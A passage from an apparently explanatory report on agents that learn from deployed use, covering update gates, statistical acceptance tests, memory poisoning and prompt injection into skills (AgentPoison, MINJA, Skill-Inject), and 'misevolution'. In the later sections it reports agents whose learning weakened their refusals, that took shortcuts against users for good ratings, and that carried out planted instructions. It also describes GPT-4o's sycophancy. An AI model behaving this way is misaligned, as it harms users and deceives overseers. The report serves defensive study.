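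OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when the A/B tests look good.

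Similarly, a reward based on customers' ratings could reinforce the retail agent's promise of free cancellation. If the promise were stored in the agent's memory, someone could find the false note and delete it. Training would instead give the model a slight tendency to be generous, which might also show up in conversations about returns and delivery charges.

### Rules at once, weights overnight

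Training on live use is slow to respond to a single mistake, so it makes sense to combine it with a faster way to change the agent. *MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for personal agents such as OpenClaw.

When failures accumulate, a model reads the failed runs and writes short rules, such as making a backup copy before modifying a file. The rules go into a library that supplies the agent's system prompt, and they take effect on the next task without any prior testing.

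MetaClaw uses a method called LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of extra weights called an adapter. A separate model scores the agent's steps to provide the rewards. Installing new weights briefly interrupts the agent, so MetaClaw waits to train until the user seems to be away. It trains during set sleeping hours, after 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity, or during a meeting in the user's Google Calendar.

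MetaClaw stamps each run with the version of the rules in force, and when the rules change, it discards all earlier runs from its training data. Suppose the agent overwrites a file without a backup and gets a low reward, and MetaClaw then adds the backup rule. Training on the old run would penalise the model for a mistake that the rule has already dealt with. Discarding old runs extends the on-policy principle from the weights to the prompt.

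Frequent rule changes can leave too little data for training. If a training step needs 200 runs and a new rule arrives every 150 runs, the step never happens. The algorithm also sends runs that reveal a failure to the rule-writer and keeps them out of the training data. Once training ends, it installs the new weights without comparing them with the old ones. Both halves of MetaClaw are therefore direct learning, even though the system is strict about which data it uses.

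Xia and colleagues tested it on simulated workdays of office and programming tasks. Part I of the test has 346 questions over 30 days, and Part II has 588 over 14. Some questions are multiple choice, and others require the agent to produce a file that passes automatic checks.

| Model and system | Part I, accuracy | Part I, files completed | Part II, accuracy | Part II, files completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
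| Kimi K2.5 alone | 21.4% | 2.0% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 with rules | 28.3% | 2.0% | 26.9% | 33.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 with rules and training | 40.6% | 16.5% | 39.6% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 41.1% | 14.7% | 44.9% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.2 with rules | 44.0% | 17.1% | 49.1% | 67.5% |

In Part I, training helped Kimi complete more files, but rules alone did not. In one task, the agent had to add a record with four fields to a log. It had the rule about how to write the time but still left out a field, and only the trained version got everything right. This somewhat supports Chen and colleagues' advice to use training when an agent ignores a rule it already has, as in the refund mistake.

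The size of the gain is less certain. Xia and colleagues wrote the benchmark themselves and warn that the figures may not transfer to real work. The benchmark reuses the same few conventions about dates, backups and file names, and the agent is told how it did after each question, unlike most deployed agents. They also didn't test training without the rules, so we can't tell whether the rules still matter once the model is trained.

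Other systems don't separate the two speeds. The Decoder's *MetaClaw framework trains AI agents while you're in meetings* contrasts MetaClaw with Princeton's OpenClaw-RL, which trains live on whatever follows an action, such as the user's reply or a test result.

### Practising on diagnosed mistakes

User reactions can instead influence training indirectly. A speaker at a 2026 conference described a slower loop in which a team uses feedback and A/B tests to write better evaluations and harder training problems, and the model then trains on those problems (AI Engineer, 2026). Chen and colleagues' version of this loop, built for their sports agent, works from diagnosed errors.

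They train only the model that writes database queries. The model that plans the agent's work keeps its weights. Each round goes through these steps:

1. The Feedback Engine diagnoses failures and records the cause of each, along with the sports concept, the user's intention and the database tables involved.
2. Software generates new questions that test the same weakness. One method writes a database query first, runs it to make sure it has an answer, and then has a model phrase the matching question. The other keeps the cause fixed and varies the concept, the intention and the tables.
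3. A larger model, Qwen3.8-Max, answers each question by working with the database, and the system records every step.
4. A filter removes faulty queries, timeouts, repeated steps and incomplete answers, as well as anything that overlaps with the test questions.
5. The query model trains on the remaining examples, mixed with a selection of earlier ones.

In the Kobe Bryant case, the model counted games he hadn't played in. The system avoids reusing the failed question, so it wouldn't train the model on Bryant's total. It might instead generate questions about other players and seasons where the answer depends on leaving out missed games. This trains the model to apply the rule and gives it less opportunity to memorise one number.

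When the rounds are over, a separate RL stage trains the model on final results. If a task has a reference query, the reward depends on whether the model's query returns the same result. For open-ended analysis, a model judges the work several times, and the reward is the share of favourable verdicts.

| Model | Routine questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.5% | 45.7% |
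| Trained on the starting examples only | 89.4% | 59.0% |
| Trained on the expanded examples | 96.7% | 70.7% |
| Expanded examples, then RL | 97.8% | 74.0% |
| The larger model that supplied the answers | 94.5% | 72.3% |

The small model outperformed its teacher, which is impressive, although the questions come from the team's own databases. The expanded examples clearly helped, but they included questions generated before any diagnosis. Chen and colleagues don't compare them with an equally large set of untargeted questions, so the diagnosis may explain only part of the improvement.

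In this loop, customers' reactions don't serve as rewards and the database supplies the evidence for each answer, so a delighted customer can't teach the model a wrong fact. This protection depends on having something like a database to check against. No query can establish whether a programmer found an edit helpful, which is the kind of judgement Cursor wants to learn from. The shop can calculate the correct amount for a refund, so practice on checked examples seems much safer there than training on customers' ratings.

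### Forgetting, and changes nobody can read

The earlier examples in the sports agent's training mix are there to limit catastrophic forgetting. A model uses the same weights for many tasks, so a change that helps one can harm another. Suppose a training step of size $\eta$ reduces the error on new data, $L_{\text{new}}$. To a first approximation, the error on old tasks changes by

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{new}}.$$

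Training on new tasks also improves performance on old tasks if the gradients for the two point in similar directions, and worsens it if they point in opposing directions. The decline doesn't show up during training because the training data contains no examples of the old tasks.

Live training can make a model worse at tasks that users haven't requested recently, because it learns from whatever people asked in the last few hours. A sports agent trained on its summer traffic would see many questions about trades and few about the playoffs, and might be worse at playoff questions when the playoffs began. Old examples would help, but live training needs on-policy data, and an earlier version of the model produced those examples. A regression test that covers rare tasks can detect the loss afterwards.

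The measured losses in these studies are small. Kimi's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell slightly when MetaClaw's training taught it to complete files. The sports agent's query model improved on all five measures from outside benchmarks, then lost 0.4 points on one of them in the RL stage. But those benchmarks also concern databases, so they don't show how training affected the model's other abilities. Some companies don't mind losing other abilities. Cassano says Cursor wants to devote all of a model's capacity to software engineering inside Cursor.

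A weight change is also very hard to inspect. A reviewer can read a new line in a prompt or compare two versions of a program, but can't find an instruction such as "be more generous with refunds" by reading a model's weights. Dzhulgakov puts a full copy of Composer 2's weights at about one terabyte, and the changes from a single step of its simulated training at perhaps a twentieth of that, or some 50 gigabytes of numbers. The only practical way to find out what an update did is to run the new model and observe its behaviour, which is why OpenAI's missing test for sycophancy mattered so much.

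Provenance is harder to track for the same reason. Zep can show which traces support a step in a skill, but each of Composer's updates blends billions of tokens into all the weights at once. A company that keeps its old versions can go back to one, but it loses everything the model has learned since. It can't withdraw a single lesson, and removing one customer's data from the weights is harder still.

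These are reasons to try other kinds of update first. In *Next-Generation Agentic Reinforcement Learning Systems Enable Self-Evolving Agents*, Yan, Fu and colleagues (2026) recommend adding missing facts to memory and correcting faulty procedures in skills. They reserve training for broad failures that persist across customers, tasks and tools, and they want every change to pass replay and regression tests. Their working prototype, AReaL 2.0, collects runs from deployed agents and trains the model's weights on them. They leave the replay-based controls and the mechanism for choosing between kinds of update to future work.

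By that standard, a $5 cancellation fee doesn't belong in the weights, because the shop may raise it to $7 next year and would then have to train the old figure out. A habit of checking the policy before quoting any price would be a better candidate. It applies to every product the shop sells and would still work if the fee changed.

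## How far an acceptance test can be trusted

The usual acceptance test runs the candidate and the current version on the same cases and compares their scores, whether the candidate is a note, a skill, a prompt, a program or a new set of weights. The test can accept a change that does nothing or does harm, and it can reject a change that would have helped. A stricter test makes fewer errors of the first kind but more of the second, unless the team collects more evidence.

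### How often luck passes for progress

Jayaram and colleagues found that task outcomes varied between identical runs, even with a temperature of zero and a fixed random seed, which they had expected to make runs comparable. With DeepSeek-V3.2, roughly 32 of the 168 AppWorld tasks switched from pass to fail or from fail to pass, while the total score barely changed.

Suppose a team tests a candidate that makes no difference at all, and each of those 32 flips is equally likely to favour either version. The gap between the two scores is then a sum of 32 coin tosses worth +1 or −1, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$ tasks, or 3.4 percentage points. The chance that the useless candidate leads by at least $g$ tasks, for an even number $g$, is

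$$P(\text{lead} \ge g) = \frac{1}{2^{32}} \sum_{w=(32+g)/2}^{32} \binom{32}{w},$$

where $w$ is the number of flips in its favour. Three possible rules compare as follows. The last column is for a candidate with a real average gain of five tasks, which wins about 58% of the flips.

| Rule for accepting | A useless change passes | At least one of ten useless changes passes | A real gain of five tasks passes |
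|---|---|---|---|
| Any gain | 43% | over 99% | about 76% |
| More than five tasks | 19% | 88% | about 50% |
| Twelve tasks or more | 2.5% | 22% | about 14% |

The middle rule is close to the practice at IBM, where Jayaram and colleagues treat differences under about five tasks as noise. Five tasks is less than one standard deviation, so the rule filters out only the smallest chance differences. It did prevent one false claim on gpt-oss-120b, where the team's memory system seemed to beat ACE by 1.2 points, or two tasks, but a second run of the same configuration matched ACE's score exactly. By contrast, DeepSeek's gain of 16 tasks from the full set of guidelines would arise by chance only about 0.35% of the time under this statistical model.

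The table depends on some assumptions that may not hold:

- The flips are independent. AppWorld's tasks come in groups of similar variants, and if the variants in a group tend to flip together, the noise is larger.
- The candidate causes no more flips than a rerun does. A new prompt could easily disturb more tasks, and 50 flips would raise the standard deviation to 7.1.
- Each of the ten comparisons uses a fresh run of the current version. If all ten use the same stored run, the 88% falls to about 60%, but the errors then come in bunches, because an unlucky stored run makes every candidate look good.

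A team can reduce the noise by running each version $r$ times and averaging the results, which divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{r}$. The team would need about ten runs of each version on all 168 tasks, or 3,360 agent runs per candidate, to accept a real five-task gain 80% of the time and a useless change only 2.5% of the time.

The team could instead use the same number of runs to test each version once on each of 1,680 different cases. This reduces the noise by the same amount and also tests whether the gain extends beyond the original 168 cases. It's the better option if the team can get the cases, but each new case needs a reliable way to tell whether the agent succeeded.

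### Small losses that add up

In Chen and colleagues' sports agent loop, new rules must raise the score by more than the noise threshold $\epsilon$, while a clean-up may lower it by up to $\epsilon$.

When a round does both, the measured result is still above where the round began. But the system can also clean up in a round where no new rule passed. The only condition is then

$$s_{t+1} \ge s_t - \epsilon,$$

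and after $k$ such rounds it guarantees only

$$s_k \ge s_0 - k\epsilon.$$

Chen and colleagues don't publish a value for $\epsilon$. If it were one point, ten clean-ups could lower the score by ten points without any of them failing its test. That is the most the rule would allow, and no one observed such a loss. The last of the team's 30 versions scored only half a point below the best.

A fixed reference closes the gap. Besides comparing each version with the one before, the gate can require

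$$s_{t+1} \ge s_{\text{ref}} - \epsilon,$$

where $s_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a chosen earlier version on the same cases. However many rounds follow, the measured loss against that version can't exceed $\epsilon$. The team should choose a new reference only when it has good evidence of an improvement, since a reference that moves every round would bring the problem back.

Medical software has the same problem. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) on approving repeated modifications to medical prediction models. Feng and colleagues studied "bio-creep", the deterioration that can follow when a regulator keeps approving versions that are each "not meaningfully worse" than the last.

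### How a held-out set wears out

Extra runs correct for luck in a single run, but not for the bias that builds up when a team keeps testing on the same cases. Suppose each of ten candidate prompts permanently changes the outcome of 32 of the 168 held-out cases, for better or worse at random, and none of them helps on average across all the requests the agent will receive. The best of the ten will still lead the current version by nearly nine tasks on average. Running it again will confirm the lead, because it really is better on those 168 cases, and the lead will disappear only when the prompt is tested on new ones.

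The next ten candidates then start from that winner. Whatever writes the changes is not shown the test cases, but each decision to accept or reject carries a little information about them and influences later changes. *PACE*, by the independent researcher ZayxShawn (2026), compares this to a scientist who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and publishes whatever looks significant. The argument draws on work by Dwork and colleagues (2015) on the reusable holdout, a method for keeping conclusions valid when earlier results on the same data guide later questions.

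A larger test set only delays the loss of reliability from repeated use, because the number of comparisons keeps growing as long as the agent keeps learning. Replacing the test cases stops this loss, but ZayxShawn doubts that an agent will often have a steady supply of new labelled data. A busy deployed agent has plenty of new traces but lacks trustworthy labels for them.

The sports agent's loop gets a new held-out set with each day's traces, which should prevent most of the loss of reliability that comes from reusing cases between rounds. Within a round, however, the same cases test each edit, the combined edits and the cleaned-up version. An edit that fails can also go back for revision with feedback from the test, so the model that writes the next attempt gets some information about the held-out cases.

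Wu and colleagues separate the two uses of data. Their system chooses a candidate on development data, freezes it, and only then tests it on a separate confirmation set. They tried this on an image classifier, where each candidate was the best of three training runs:

| Candidate | Gain on development data | Gain on confirmation data | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11.69 points | 11.95 points | Accept |
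| Second | 0.43 points | −0.02 points | Reject |

Only the large gain was confirmed. On a third set of 12,804 images, the second candidate led by just 0.04 points. But each confirmation used 25,000 images, which took half a minute to process. Testing an agent on that many cases would take far more time and computation if each case needed several minutes and a few dozen tool calls.

### Rules with a stated error rate

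Several recent methods replace the plain threshold with a rule whose rate of false acceptances has a proven limit. ZayxShawn's rule, also called PACE, works like a bet against the claim that the candidate is no better:

1. The gate starts with a stake of 1 and runs both versions on one case at a time.
2. If both succeed or both fail, the stake stays the same.
3. If only the candidate succeeds, the stake grows by half. If only the current version succeeds, the stake halves.
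4. If the stake reaches 20, the gate accepts the candidate. If the cases run out first, it rejects it.

When the candidate is no better, the bet is at best fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty. This limit holds however often the team looks at the results, so the test can stop as soon as the stake reaches 20. That takes eight wins in a row, or ten wins if the candidate loses once.

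However, the rule misses small improvements. At these settings, the stake tends to shrink unless the candidate wins at least 63% of the cases on which the two versions differ. The candidate with the five-task gain in the earlier example wins 58%, so PACE would usually reject it no matter how many cases the team supplied. With a smaller bet, PACE would eventually accept it, but at IBM's rate of flips that would typically take around 1,300 cases.

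The 5% limit also applies to each candidate separately. If ten useless candidates arrive, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 40%. Wu and colleagues instead set a limit for the whole life of the system. With a total of 5%, one of their schedules allows the $k$-th test an error rate of

$$\alpha_k = \frac{0.05}{k(k+1)}.$$

The first test has an error rate of 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%, and these rates never add up to more than 5%. This keeps the probability of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement below 5%, as long as each test is valid and the objective stays the same. But later candidates need much stronger evidence. In one calculation with up to 512 observations, the test accepted a weak but real improvement 28.7% of the time at a 5% error rate, and 4.6% of the time at the tenth test's rate of 0.045%. With the same data and the 0.045% rate,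 no other test could have accepted the improvement more than 14.6% of the time.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents a method called TRUST, which limits the expected share of accepted changes that cause an unacceptable loss. The number of such changes allowed can therefore grow as the agent accepts more updates. A language model sets how much of the error budget to use on each candidate. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model being right, since a poor allocation only wastes some of the budget. This is much safer than letting the model decide whether a candidate passes.

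The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues count a loss as unacceptable only if it is ten points or more, and they allow such losses in up to 30% of accepted changes. Their proof also assumes a limit on how much reusing test cases can inflate a candidate's score, but the researchers have no way to work out that limit from data.

An update can also change the conditions in which the agent works. If the retail agent starts quoting the cancellation fee, customers will reply differently, and stored conversations will no longer represent the ones it will have. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) adds a correction for this shift to a lifetime error budget. The statistical parts of the method have published proofs individually, but Sengupta doesn't prove that the combination is safe when the agent itself proposes the changes.

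*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the resources required for verification and evaluation limit how far reliable improvement can go. This fits the arithmetic above. Once the large gains have been made, each remaining one is small, and detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many test cases.

### The same learner under different gates

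To find out what a gate contributes, an experiment has to keep the learner the same and change only the rule for accepting updates. Such experiments are rare, and the four described here all use benchmarks or artificial tasks, not a live product.

Gao and colleagues ran the largest comparison. Agents based on two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, edited their own reasoning, memory, routing and workflow over 30 rounds, on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark. Each gate had 200 validation cases, and the team kept another 300 only for measuring the results. They repeated every run with five random seeds. The table averages the six combinations of model and benchmark.

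| Gate | Final gain in points | Accepted changes that weren't improvements | Real improvements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any gain passes | 23.6 | 45.6% | 51% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8% |
| Lifetime error budget | 2.8 | 0% | 1% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 14% |

Nearly half of the changes the "any gain" rule accepted were useless or harmful, but it also accepted half of the real improvements, which made up for most of the damage. Its agents finished only about a point behind TRUST's and did better in two of the six settings. Their scores fell further along the way, however, with the worst drop averaging about five points, compared with 0.05 for TRUST. Customers would have used the product during those drops, even if only the final score may matter in a benchmark.

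The lifetime budget leads to the opposite error. The version in the table accepted three changes across all its runs, and a second version accepted none. With 200 cases, hardly any candidate could produce strong enough evidence to pass. A gate this strict keeps out bad changes, but it also prevents the agent from learning much.

ZayxShawn tested the rule on a simpler learner, in which another model rewrote the system prompt of a small Qwen2.5 agent for school mathematics. The gate reused 40 problems, and ZayxShawn checked its decisions on 120 others. In the first experiment, the prompt contained one harmful instruction, and removing it was the only big improvement available. The "any gain" rule accepted three or more changes per run, of which 30–42% didn't help, while PACE accepted only the removal. With the middle-sized model, both rules ended at the same accuracy. With the largest, PACE's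 average was higher, but by less than the variation between runs. When the planted instruction was milder, PACE gained 14 points and the "any gain" rule gained 18.

In the second experiment, the agent's answers varied randomly and no large improvement was available. The looser rule accepted 13–21 changes per run, most or all of them useless, and the weakest agent lost 4.9 points. PACE accepted almost nothing. These conditions may be closer to those of a mature product, where most of the easy improvements have already been made. But the models were tiny by current standards, and each experiment used only five seeds.

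Wu and colleagues repeated a 40-round run 2,000 times, which was feasible because the task, choosing settings for a method of calculating integrals, takes little compute. When eight test problems decided each change, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one change that wasn't an improvement. Adding a full confirmation test reduced that share to zero and raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%, but required about nine times as many evaluations. At a stricter accuracy requirement, the eight-problem test made no mistakes, so the confirmation test only added evaluations. In neither case did the lifetime budget bring a visible benefit over an ordinary 5% limit per test.

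These three comparisons set a loose gate against a strict one. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) tests removing the gate altogether. Its agent rewrites its own strategy, skills and procedures, and normally keeps a new version as its best only if that version scores strictly higher on held-out tasks. Without that selection, the agent scored 100% on the tasks it learned from but 67% on the test. The 33-point gap shows how badly practice scores can mislead, but it doesn't measure the gate's benefit, because the agent may still have improved on the version it started from.

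Nguyen and colleagues also ran Dynamic Cheatsheet, which has no gate, on the same underlying models. It was among the best methods on household tasks, at 70.7%, but it scored 0.14 on a shopping benchmark, compared with 0.43 for an agent that learned nothing. Their own gated agent did not do significantly worse than the agent without learning on any of four benchmarks. The two systems differ in other ways, so the gate may not explain all of the contrast. Still, a gate that can fall back to the original agent protects fairly directly against a drop that large.

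A gate with too little data can be worse than none, as Zha and colleagues' results with a 15-case gate for parcel disputes suggested. Together, the experiments suggest that strict gates reliably block bad changes, but that their effect on the final score is small and depends on how many good changes they also block.

### Judges that share the mistake

This arithmetic assumes the scores are right on average. If a judge makes the same mistake every time, more runs only narrow the gate's confidence interval around a wrong score.

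Suppose the shop tests its retail agent on 168 conversations, 20 of which are late cancellations, and the judge is a model that hasn't seen the fee policy. A candidate that promises free cancellation could look better to this judge in all 20. Its lead would be about 3.5 standard deviations, enough to pass every rule in the first table. If those 20 conversations came first, PACE would accept the candidate after eight.

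The risk is greatest when the judge and the writer of the change make the same mistakes. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agentic Artifact Creation*, a survey of 259 works, that a learned judge may add little independent evidence if it shares the preferences or blind spots of the model that produced the work. Using a different model as the judge helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. Both might, for example, prefer a generous answer to a correct one.

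A program that checks results doesn't have a model's biases, but it can still miss problems. Zhou and colleagues note that a passing software test checks only selected behaviour and doesn't establish that a patch is good or secure.

A human check can take less work than expected, because only the cases where the two versions get different verdicts affect the comparison. In IBM's example, an expert would have to read about 32 pairs of runs instead of 168. The expert should also read a sample of the ties, since the judge may have passed both versions when one of them was wrong.

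### Cases that aren't in the test

A test also can't measure performance in situations it doesn't contain. If a situation comes up in one run out of a thousand, a random set of 168 cases has an 85% chance of missing it. If it comes up in one run out of a hundred, the chance is still 18%.

A few test cases on a subject aren't enough either. During the playoffs, only 3.4% of the questions to Chen and colleagues' sports agent were about player transactions, so a random set of 200 questions would contain about seven. A change that ruined half of the answers on that subject would spoil only three or four, which is easily mistaken for random variation. In the off-season, the share rose to 32.1%, so the same fault would spoil about 32 answers in 200.

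An average can hide a loss in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues' agent improved from 64.6% to 69.3% on household tasks overall, but got 6.5 points worse on tasks that involved cleaning an object.

An acceptance test can include a minimum number of cases for each important situation and set a separate pass mark for each group, but every extra pass mark adds another chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent groups and a 5% false-alarm rate in each, a harmless change would fail at least one of them 64% of the time. It therefore makes sense to let a failed group block release only in the few situations where a mistake would be serious, run those cases several times, and rely on monitoring after release for the rest.

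## Harms that a task score does not show

A team can test a change on many cases with a reliable judge and still release something harmful, because the test scores only whether the agent did its task. If the retail agent learned to quote the right refund and also to send a copy of every order to an outside address, it would still pass on every refund conversation.

Learning can turn an outsider's message into a lasting instruction, carry one customer's details into another's conversation, or make the agent more likely to do things it used to refuse. The task score can stay level or rise in each case.

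### Instructions planted by outsiders

A production trace contains a lot of text that the company didn't write, such as customers' messages, web pages and tool results. An attacker can hide instructions for the agent in any of it, which is called prompt injection. A successful attack usually affects one conversation, but if the agent saves a lesson from that conversation to shared memory, the attack can affect every later run that loads the lesson.

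Chalef and colleagues cite two research attacks on agent memory. In AgentPoison (2024), the attacker adds records to the memory that influence the agent only when a later request contains a particular trigger. In MINJA (2025), the attacker has no access to the memory and only sends queries, which lead the agent to write the harmful records itself. MINJA is more worrying for direct learning because anyone who can message the agent can try to influence what it remembers.

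In *Skill-Inject*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents carry out harmful instructions placed inside a skill. They added instructions to 23 skills and tested agents on 202 pairings of an instruction with an ordinary task. Some instructions were plainly harmful. Others, such as backing up files to an outside server, could be fine or harmful depending on the company's policy. When given no policy, agents carried out 41% to 79% of the policy-dependent instructions. For the plainly harmful ones, the rate ranged from 8.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 68.3% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini.

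Newer models may resist the instructions better. The experimenters also put the instructions into the skills by hand, so the results don't show how often a hostile message in a trace would survive a compiler like Zep's.

Attackers already publish malicious skills. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two public registries in January 2026 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630. The team may have missed others, because it ran only the 4,287 skills that an initial scan had flagged. A single actor had produced 54.1% of the malicious skills, and the registries removed all 157 after the team reported them.

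The problem looks worse on ClawHub, a registry for OpenClaw skills. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco count of over 800 malicious skills there, roughly 20% of the registry. *MalSkillBench* (2026) describes a skill that, after one use, caused every later session to run the attacker's code, even if the user never called the skill again.

People wrote and published these skills, so the counts don't measure how often an agent learns a malicious skill from its own traces. The counts matter most to a company whose learning system also imports public skills.

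### The evidence for each defence

Chalef and colleagues list five threats to a service that learns skills: leaked personal data, injected instructions, false outcomes, evidence that crosses from one organisation to another, and procedures that are unsafe in themselves. They match each threat to controls but don't test how well those controls work.

| Defence | What it should prevent | What could still get through | Evidence |
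|---|---|---|---|
| Models read trace text as data, not as instructions | A hostile message directs the model that writes the lesson | A harmful step that looks like part of the procedure | Untested in Zep's evaluation |
| Only authenticated verdicts count | An attacker labels a harmful run a success | A run that completes the task and also does something harmful | Untested in Zep's evaluation |
| Scanners check each lesson or skill | Known attack patterns reach the library | Instructions that are harmful only in some companies, or behaviour hidden in code | Other researchers' tests show partial protection |
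| A person approves skills that use sensitive tools | A dangerous skill goes live automatically | A harmful step that the reviewer doesn't notice | Untested in Zep's evaluation |

The first defence, separating instructions from data, suits traces better than skills, because a model that summarises a trace never needs to obey anything in it. Schmotz and colleagues argue that the separation is much less useful for skills, which consist entirely of instructions. The best time to stop a harmful step is therefore before it enters the skill.

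When the system prompt contained a policy against the added action, the rate at which three of the models carried it out fell from 46.8% to 26.1% on average. Schmotz and colleagues also had models screen skills before use. These screeners approved 88–99% of the clean skills and recognised most of the altered ones, but most screeners also rejected altered skills when the company's policy explicitly allowed the added action.

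Scanners that only read a skill have a further problem, which is that malicious skills are rare in most collections. If a share $b$ of skills is malicious, and a scanner flags a share $s$ of the malicious skills and $f$ of the harmless ones, the share of its alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{sb}{sb + f(1-b)}.$$

Suppose a scanner flags 98% of malicious skills ($s = 0.98$) and 5% of harmless ones ($f = 0.05$). At the rate of malicious skills found in the January survey, only about 3% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 83% on a registry where 20% of skills are malicious. Liu, Chen and colleagues found a similarly low share of correct alarms in practice. Among the scanners they compared that never ran the skills, the best was correct in at most 1.1% of its alarms. Their own method, which also observed the skills running, reached 99.6%.

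False alarms matter less for a company that compiles its own skills. With 60 skills, the hypothetical scanner would raise about three false alarms, which a person can check in an afternoon. Missed attacks are the bigger worry. *SkillScreen* (2026), for instance, describes a detector that sends suspicious skill text to a human reviewer but doesn't cover behaviour found only in the accompanying code.

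An ordinary performance gate could easily miss a planted instruction. The agent can do the customer's task and the attacker's in the same run, and an instruction that waits for a trigger does nothing in a replay without one. A better test would be to run the candidate in an isolated environment with fake passwords and keys, as Liu, Chen and colleagues did, and watch whether it sends them anywhere or contacts unknown servers.

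That test could miss a trigger too, so the team should also test the learning process. It could put harmless, clearly marked instructions into some test traces and check whether any of those instructions end up in a lesson. Direct learning leaves no time for the first test, but the team can still run the second on a copy of the system.

### Private details in shared lessons

A lesson can leak information without any attacker. Suppose the retail agent saves a note that the customer with order #CN-6633 cancelled because of an illness and received $28. If the note goes into shared memory, the agent might mention the order, or even the illness, to the next person who cancels.

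The risk grows with the number of people who share a memory. Tablan and colleagues used Spark, a memory service that makes a lesson available to every agent connected to the same memory, across users and models. Their rule of copying important values exactly caused no privacy problem in a benchmark with simulated customers, but with real customers one of those values could be an account number. Spark can divide its knowledge into isolated domains, each with its own access rules.

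Besides using placeholders and scanning for personal data, Zep gives each deployed agent its own store of traces and skills. It scans both the proposed change and the finished skill. If a trace includes a document that only some users may read, Zep stores only a reference to it, so the compiler never receives the content. Before a skill can be used in another store, a person must approve the transfer and the skill must also pass that store's checks.

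Removing names and order numbers doesn't always make a record anonymous. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that built a tool for removing personal details from customer data and later reused it on medical records. The tool removed only a fixed list of details, such as names and phone numbers, and left in ages and postal codes, which together can identify a patient.

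Scanners also have to distinguish private values from useful ones. A strict scanner might flag the numbered tool names in Zep's banking skills as account numbers, but the agent may be unable to do the task without them.

Separate stores protect privacy better because they don't depend on recognising what is private, but fewer people benefit from each lesson. A reasonable compromise is to keep personal details in each customer's own store and let only checked procedures into the shared one.

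A task score won't detect a leak of personal details, since the agent can mention another customer's illness and still refund the right amount. Replay might give a higher score to a memory full of personal details if the same customers appear in the practice and test cases. In a separate test, the team could give one test customer a made-up name, order number and illness, let the system learn, and then search the stored lessons for those details. The team should also question the agent as a different customer, because a text search would miss a paraphrase.

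Chalef and colleagues ran a related search to check whether their office-operations skills contained benchmark answers. They found no database identifiers, and the few matches with hidden test values were field names, common words and one service name. These results suggest that the skills didn't contain answers, but they don't measure how well the service removes customers' details.

### Learning that weakens refusals

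Shao and colleagues call it "misevolution" when an agent's own learning leads to harmful behaviour that nobody intended. They tested the safety of existing self-improving systems before and after learning. In two experiments, the systems learned from ordinary programming tasks, and the team then asked them for harmful code. The last column shows the result after the team added a short instruction. For memory, they instructed the agent to treat past experience as a reference and make its own decision. For the workflow, they instructed the step that chooses an answer to pay attention to safety.

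| What changed | Measure | Before learning | After learning | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (Qwen3-Coder-480B) | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory (Qwen3-Coder-480B) | Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow (Qwen2.5-72B) | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow (Qwen2.5-72B) | Successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

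The workflow experiment included a performance gate. The system tried 20 rounds of changes, and the team kept the workflow that scored best on a programming test. That workflow, which looked harmless, answered each request three times and then chose one of the answers.

Simple arithmetic suggests why this could reduce refusals. If each attempt refuses 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, and the system always prefers an answer to a refusal, it refuses only when all three attempts do:

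$$0.363^3 \approx 0.048.$$

That is close to the measured 5.6%, though the match may be partly a coincidence because three attempts at the same request aren't independent. However, Shao and colleagues found that the choosing step could favour a more detailed answer that was also more harmful.

The memory result is harder to explain, because the agent had stored strategies for fixing bugs, which contain no obvious encouragement to write harmful code. Shao and colleagues suggest that agents rely too heavily on past experience. However, the comparison is with an agent that had no memory, so the extra text itself may account for some of the fall. Giving that agent unrelated text of the same length would help separate the two explanations.

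A second memory experiment is closer to the refund example. The team wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. With these histories in memory, seven leading models of 2025 took the shortcut against the interests of the user or the company in 71.8% of cases on average. They never did so without the memories. In one case, a user had been shot, and the medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. The reminder to treat memories as references reduced the rate to 51.4%. Because the team designed the histories to mislead, these rates measure how readily models follow a bad pattern, not how often one arises.

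The team also simulated 100 rounds of customer service with one model. The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings.

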